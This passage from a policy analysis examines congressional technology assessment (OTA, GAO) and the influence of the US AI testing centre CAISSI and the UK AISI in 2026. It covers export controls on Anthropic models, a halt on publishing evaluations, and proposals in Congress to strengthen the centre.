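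OTA's best chance of revival came in 2019, when a bipartisan House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended a new version of it (Graves and Schuman, 2019, *Fact Sheet*) and the House voted to give it $6 million. The final budget contained nothing for OTA. Congress instead raised GAO's budget by $40 million, partly to hire more science staff (Physics Today, 2020, *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*).

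Support has since declined. Takano's bill had 51 House co-sponsors in 2019–20, including the Republican Elise Stefanik, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* from the Center for Study of Responsive Law (CSRL), a group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The number fell to 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that, all of them Democrats. The Senate version had a Republican sponsor, Thom Tillis (MeriTalk, *Lawmakers offer bill to revive office of tech assessment*). In April 2026, CSRL reported that the House sponsors planned to try again.

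A review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) also appeared in 2019. It found that Congress needed more technical knowledge and was losing the capacity to use it. Committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings by 63% over a similar period. NAPA recommended four changes:

- GAO should do more technology assessments;
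- the Congressional Research Service should give more quick advice on science;
- a new congressional science adviser should help committees to recruit specialists and watch for emerging issues;
- a council led by the adviser, with members from GAO, the Research Service and the National Academies, should limit duplication.

NAPA didn't evaluate whether to revive OTA because it believed Congress had already given OTA's job to GAO. Michael McCord, who served on NAPA's panel, added that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to bring OTA back, so he doubted that support for a new one would last. The argument is realistic, but it uses past votes to predict what Congress will support, whereas Congress had asked what it needed.

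Congress didn't create the science adviser's post. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, published the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that would establish the post in law.

### GAO's technology team

GAO began assessing technology in 2002 with a $500,000 trial on using fingerprints and other body measurements at the border. GAO produced only 16 assessments between then and 2019, when it created the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team started with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140. GAO's latest budget testimony gives no separate figure for the team.

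According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. It has averaged about five assessments a year, up from about one a year before.

*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 finished and continuing GAO assessments since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles. Three of these deal with how developers train generative AI, its commercial development, and its effects on people and the environment. Most of the others cover uses such as medical diagnosis, drug development and predicting natural disasters. None of the titles refers to testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026 GAO also published a framework for judging how competitive the United States is in AI (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Unveils Framework to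 Assess AI Competitiveness*).

GAO's staff argue that they already do much of what Congress needs. In The Hill, they cited their guide to holding government agencies accountable for how they use AI, and training that had reached more than 500 congressional staff. The team also has some advantages over OTA. It publishes short explainers as well as long studies, and it belongs to a large agency that works for the leaders of over 90% of Congress's standing committees. Closing the team would draw less attention than abolishing a separate office, so it would be less appealing as a symbolic cut.

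McCord objected that GAO is designed to look backward rather than forward. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that GAO has published two papers on future trends, the first in 2025 and the second, on brain implants, general-purpose robots and debris in orbit, in April 2026. Graves and Schuman consider OTA's informal help to congressional staff at least as important as its reports, because it gave members access to experts who knew a subject in depth. GAO's consultations are a form of the same service, but 90 in a year is only about one for every six members of Congress.

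The team's legal position is weak because Congress has never passed a law giving GAO the job of technology assessment. Congress has instead relied on instructions in the reports that accompany its annual budgets. A second NSCEB draft, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would establish the team in law for ten years with $13.4 million a year. That is roughly a third of OTA's last budget, which was worth about $37 million in 2019 prices. In July 2026 both drafts still needed sponsors.

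GAO as a whole is shrinking. Its budget has been flat since 2024, and even with the increase it has requested for 2027, it would have about 10% fewer staff than at the end of 2024. The president has nominated a White House budget official to lead it for a 15-year term. The nominee promised to be impartial, but Senate Democrats criticised his ties to the budget director, Russell Vought, according to FedScoop.

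GAO's team therefore fills much of the gap, because it can explain a technology to Congress and set out the choices. But Congress still has nobody of its own who specialises in questioning a frontier AI developer's test results.

### Why legislatures still need their own experts

A legislature might try to rely on the government's specialists instead. Britain has more of them than most countries, but in 2026 a House of Commons committee had trouble meeting them. The Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet AISI as part of its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. AISI didn't confirm the request until September, and then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs are away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote on 7 September that the request had been central to gathering evidence for the inquiry, and asked for a reply within eight days (Business and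 Trade Committee).

The government had just moved AISI to a new department, so one late reply doesn't show that AISI was avoiding scrutiny. But the case illustrates that AISI works for ministers. Under the government's long-standing rules, civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers. If MPs want to know whether ministers have ignored a warning from AISI, they may have to ask those same ministers for permission to hear from its staff.

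POST can't solve this problem alone, because it has no access to unreleased models or to AISI's confidential results. But its staff can read everything AISI has published, tell MPs which tests are missing, and suggest questions that a minister can't answer with generalities. They can do this even in weeks when nobody at AISI is available.

In the United States, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus in November 2026. They said recent incidents had shown that Congress needs to understand AI's risks better, and they plan to invite developers, officials and independent experts to brief them (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Such briefings are useful, but when developers describe their own work, the caucus will face the problem Senator Bartlett raised in 1963 unless its members have staff who can tell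 when the developers have left something out.

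## How much influence has the US AI testing centre had?

Unlike Congress, the US executive branch already employs people who specialise in questioning a frontier AI developer's test results. They work at the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). Transformer reports that its staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But no official or company has to act on the centre's findings.

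In 2026, the government blocked one company's models and delayed another's while the centre was testing frontier models. These events give some idea of how much technical expertise counts without legal force. If good evidence is persuasive by itself, it should have affected those decisions.

### Voluntary agreements and a four-day director

The centre made its first voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers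 often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

The centre had already lost a director by then. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was out after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Washington Post's account that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, because the department's gives no reason for the change.

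A former Anthropic employee who tests Anthropic's models has a possible conflict of interest. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with the company, and Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to that hostility. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

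### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the classified hacking test and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order rules out any compulsory licence.

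The Commerce Department, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is only one of the bodies that the three agencies must consult, and the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it about which models to cover. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with a rejected draft from May and finds that the White House added the commerce secretary to the consultation after that draft. The draft had allowed 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

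Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Choosing the NSA is easy to defend, since it knows far more about hacking than a small civilian office. Under its mandate, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

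The other two agencies are harder to justify. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury understands threats to banks but not the wider risks of AI. The order also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it leaves unclear who should do technical work such as building the benchmark.

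That gap may have given the centre some influence that the order doesn't mention, because agencies without enough testers have to borrow them. In July, Transformer cited reports that the centre would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary framework. The White House said it finished the framework by the August deadline, according to The Next Web. It hasn't published the text, so outsiders can't see what role the centre was given.

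### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable was the version for the general public, with stronger safeguards. The order effectively took both models off the market, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The classified testing process didn't exist yet. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned the government of a loophole that would let foreign adversaries use the models to find flaws in software.

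The centre exists to check warnings like this. Its staff could have tested how often the loophole worked and whether it gave an attacker anything that other models didn't. They had apparently tested the model only days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do.

Yet Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect. It attributes the decision to a struggle between people with access to the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who didn't normally handle AI policy, listened to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. She and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on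 restoring access. Transformer describes the centre as similarly peripheral when the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it for release on 9 July.

This evidence is limited because it comes largely from unnamed officials, and the centre's results, which may have supported the government's actions, haven't been published. The centre may also have mattered more after the ban than before it. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials, and the government worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned. If so, the centre's experts helped decide how Anthropic should repair its safeguards, while politicians decided whether to block the models. Still, the centre belongs to the same department as the bureau that imposed the ban, so this was a good opportunity for its tests to shape a decision even though no law required the government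 to use them.

### What did the publication halt cover?

On 9 June, three days before the ban, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. The centre would continue to test models and share results within the government. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News said the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

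That is too broad. The centre's news page at NIST lists several publications from after the halt:

| Publication | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model from the Chinese company Z.ai | 17 July 2026 |
| Assessment of Kimi K3, with AISI | Model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026, updated 12 August |
| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Model from Z.ai | After the model's release on 14 August 2026 |
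| Practices for incident readiness | How to prepare for accidents while training and testing models | After the renaming |
| Draft practices for evaluating uplift | How to measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

All three models are Chinese, and the other two documents concern methods. The halt therefore seems to cover reports on American companies' models. The government might instead have lifted the halt for only some kinds of report, and it's impossible to be sure without the text of the instruction.

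The public may also have lost less from the halt than the headlines suggested. The centre's best-known reports before June were about the Chinese company DeepSeek, and NIST's page appears to list no full assessment of an American model since joint tests with AISI under President Biden. The public mainly lost the prospect of a government report on Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, both of which the government was restricting at the time.

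NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what such a report could contain. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on AISI's practice corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It got to step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and two models whose weights are private completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

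The assessment is careful work that states the number of attempts and the token limit, and warns that the practice network has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. But ten attempts are very few. A model with a 25% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would have about a 24% chance of succeeding no more than once in ten.

But the American models are not named, so a hospital can't tell which of them would be most dangerous in an attacker's hands, only that some are much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

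There is a reasonable security argument for treating the two groups differently. Anyone can download the weights of these Chinese models and test them, so a report gives attackers little help. A report on an American model might help them choose which one to steal or trick. The Journal attributed the halt to concern about cyber attacks and biological weapons. However, AISI has published hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so British officials evidently consider some summary scores safe to release.

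The pattern also suits the administration politically, because the published reports mostly document the weaknesses of foreign rivals. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised those reports for steering businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, but he was concerned about the halt. In a letter of 26 June, he accepted that the NSA should have a leading role but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

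### Under White House supervision

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

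CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, a change of name that brought no new powers. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

A change in supervision could matter more. On 12 October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

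Critics fear that the White House could tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center says some AI developers have donated to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. Nobody has reported officials altering a result. But the White House has influenced who leads the centre and what it publishes, and an informal arrangement makes it harder to trace who held back a report or why.

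Supporters reply that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June support their case, since the centre had little say over the Anthropic ban while it sat inside the department that imposed it. But closer White House involvement had probably begun by then. The Information's source at the Commerce Department said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October, or around April. If that is right, two months of shared management hadn't given the centre much influence over the decision.

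Britain also moved its testers closer to the head of government in July, when it put AISI in the prime minister's office. That makes it hard to argue that such a move is harmful in itself. It matters more whether the testers can still publish results that embarrass the government or a favoured company.

### How does AISI compare?

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None |
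| Vulnerabilities credited in company reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Links with security agencies | Runs a taskforce of experts from across government; the NSA leads on classified hacking tests | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre; a former GCHQ official was interim director |
| Place in government | NIST, with informal White House supervision | Prime minister's office |
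| Public results for named American models since June 2026 | None on NIST's list | AISI remains free to publish some |

The second row comes from Transformer, which examined the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models. It is the clearest evidence that AISI has influenced the companies more than the US centre has. Neither body can force the companies to act, so legal power doesn't explain the difference. AISI's much larger budget and staff probably explain at least part of it, because more testers with more computing power find more flaws.

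Company reports are an imperfect measure, though, because a company chooses whom to credit and the centre may have passed on flaws that were too sensitive to mention. OpenAI did credit the centre publicly in September 2025, saying it had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

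OpenAI's quick response shows that expertise can be effective without legal power when a company has its own reasons to listen. OpenAI didn't want attackers to hijack its product. It has since urged the government to strengthen the centre, and it may also prefer dealing with technical staff to bargaining with politicians. A finding that a company should delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of influence, and neither AISI nor the centre has been credited with one.

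AISI also seems to have more influence within its own government. Transformer reports that its work informs regulators and that it has partnerships with other agencies. Some of these links depended on individuals such as Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser until September, so Transformer's July comparison may now somewhat overstate AISI's influence.

Since June, developers have known that the US government is willing to block a model, so they have a stronger reason to cooperate with the American centre's "voluntary" tests. On 21 July Google said it had given the government access to a new cybersecurity model before its release. The threat of a block could give the centre an advantage over AISI, which has no comparable threat behind it. But the power to block a model belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can act whether or not the centre has found a problem.

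The centre could also gain influence through government purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to evaluate AI models as part of procurement. A company that wants to sell to the government would have a commercial reason to care about the results. It's not yet clear whether any company has lost a contract because of a poor result.

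### Why would officials invest in expertise?

In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty used game theory to work out when officials will become experts. Officials in their model are either "slackers", who care about pay and effort but not policy, or "zealots", who care about what the government does. Both can spend time and effort learning a subject, but what they learn is useful mainly in their government job. The legislature can't simply pay for this knowledge, because it can't easily check who has it, but it can give officials discretion, the freedom to make decisions themselves.

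Slackers don't value discretion, so they don't invest in expertise. Zealots invest if they expect to use what they learn, so they need discretion and enough job security to still be there when they can use it. The legislature will give them discretion only if the benefit of better-informed decisions outweighs the risk that zealots will pursue their own aims. The model therefore implies that a government that wants experts has to give some power to people with strong views, and can't expect its experts to be entirely neutral.

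As a simplified example, suppose a zealot values a better decision at 100 points and needs an expected benefit of at least 30 points to justify learning enough to improve it. If they have an 80% chance of keeping their job and a 50% chance that anyone will use their findings, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 points, so the effort is worthwhile. If the chance that anyone will use the findings drops to 20%, the expected benefit falls to 16 points and they stop making the effort.

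In 2026 the centre's staff had reason to lower both estimates. The government made its biggest decisions about AI systems with little input from them, and their leaders kept changing. The model predicts that people who care about policy would then leave, or put less effort into knowledge that only an overseer can use. The Associated Press reports departures from the centre, which fits the prediction but is weak evidence without numbers or reasons. The Kimi K3 assessment came out six weeks after the reported halt and shows no obvious loss of skill. This is also consistent with the model, because the staff who wrote it had already learned how to do such work.

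AI departs from the model's assumptions in an important way, because most knowledge of frontier models is very valuable outside government. Even a slacker might join the centre to learn about them and then sell that knowledge to a company. The model still helps to explain investment in less marketable knowledge, such as how to run a classified test or which questions a company avoided last year. An oversight body needs staff who know these things, but low discretion gives them little reason to learn.

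High industry pay could also leave the centre with a larger share of zealots, since people who care mainly about money have better offers elsewhere. Politicians might then trust the staff less and give them even less authority. Burns's removal is at least consistent with this. The White House reportedly rejected Burns, a respected researcher, because of his former employer, even though the job carried no power over companies.

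AISI is a challenge for the simplest form of the theory, because it has recruited more than a hundred specialists even though its staff have no formal power over companies. Publishing may partly take the place of discretion, because researchers who can't decide anything can still change what other people think and do. If so, the publication halt took away one of the main rewards the American centre could offer specialists who care about policy, as well as reducing the information available to the public.

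### Proposals to strengthen the centre

Congress has never passed a law that sets out the centre's current duties. Members have proposed three main changes, none of which had taken effect by late 2026:

| Change | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A basis in law | AI Security and Innovation Act | The House Science Committee worked on the text in late June; the bill had not become law in July |
| More money | Up to $20 million in the same bill; $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act | The centre's allocation was still $10 million in November |
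| A move out of NIST | A study in the first bill; a move within the Commerce Department in the second | The centre was still part of NIST in December |

The AI Security and Innovation Act has the more realistic aims. It would put most of the centre's existing work into law, which would make it harder to abolish the centre and might reassure specialists who worry about job security. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do slightly more of its current work, and do it slightly better.

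But the events of 2026 would probably have been much the same under such a law. The White House could still have rejected Burns, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could still have banned Mythos without asking the centre. A law would have protected the centre's reports only if Congress had included a duty to publish them.

Under a procedural rule, the House Appropriations Committee sets a ceiling on how much a bill like this can allocate, and the centre's ceiling is $20 million. Supporters wanted to add closer to $100 million but had to drop their amendments. Even $20 million is less of an increase than it seems, because the centre had about $15 million to spend in 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. More money would buy more tests, and the comparison with AISI suggests that these would help the centre find more flaws and gain influence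 with companies, but the money wouldn't give officials any new reason to read the results.

Supporters of moving the centre out of NIST argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a successful American product. The centre's own mandate has the same tension, because it tests American models but also has to protect American companies from foreign regulation it considers burdensome.

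Some House members have discussed the Departments of Energy, War and State as alternative homes for the centre, according to Transformer. Energy looks the most suitable, because it has supercomputers and long experience with secret weapons research. The Department of War was in open conflict with Anthropic, so a centre there would struggle to appear neutral. Any move would disrupt a small team, which might lose the benefit of NIST's flexible pay rules and scientific reputation.

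None of these proposals directly addresses what went wrong in June, when the government could ignore its own testers. Congress could fix that more simply by requiring the Commerce Department to get a written assessment from the centre before it restricts a model, and to give written reasons if it disagrees, with a classified version where necessary. In an emergency, the department could act first and get the assessment within a few days. This need not have delayed the decision on Mythos 5 much, since the centre had apparently just tested the model.
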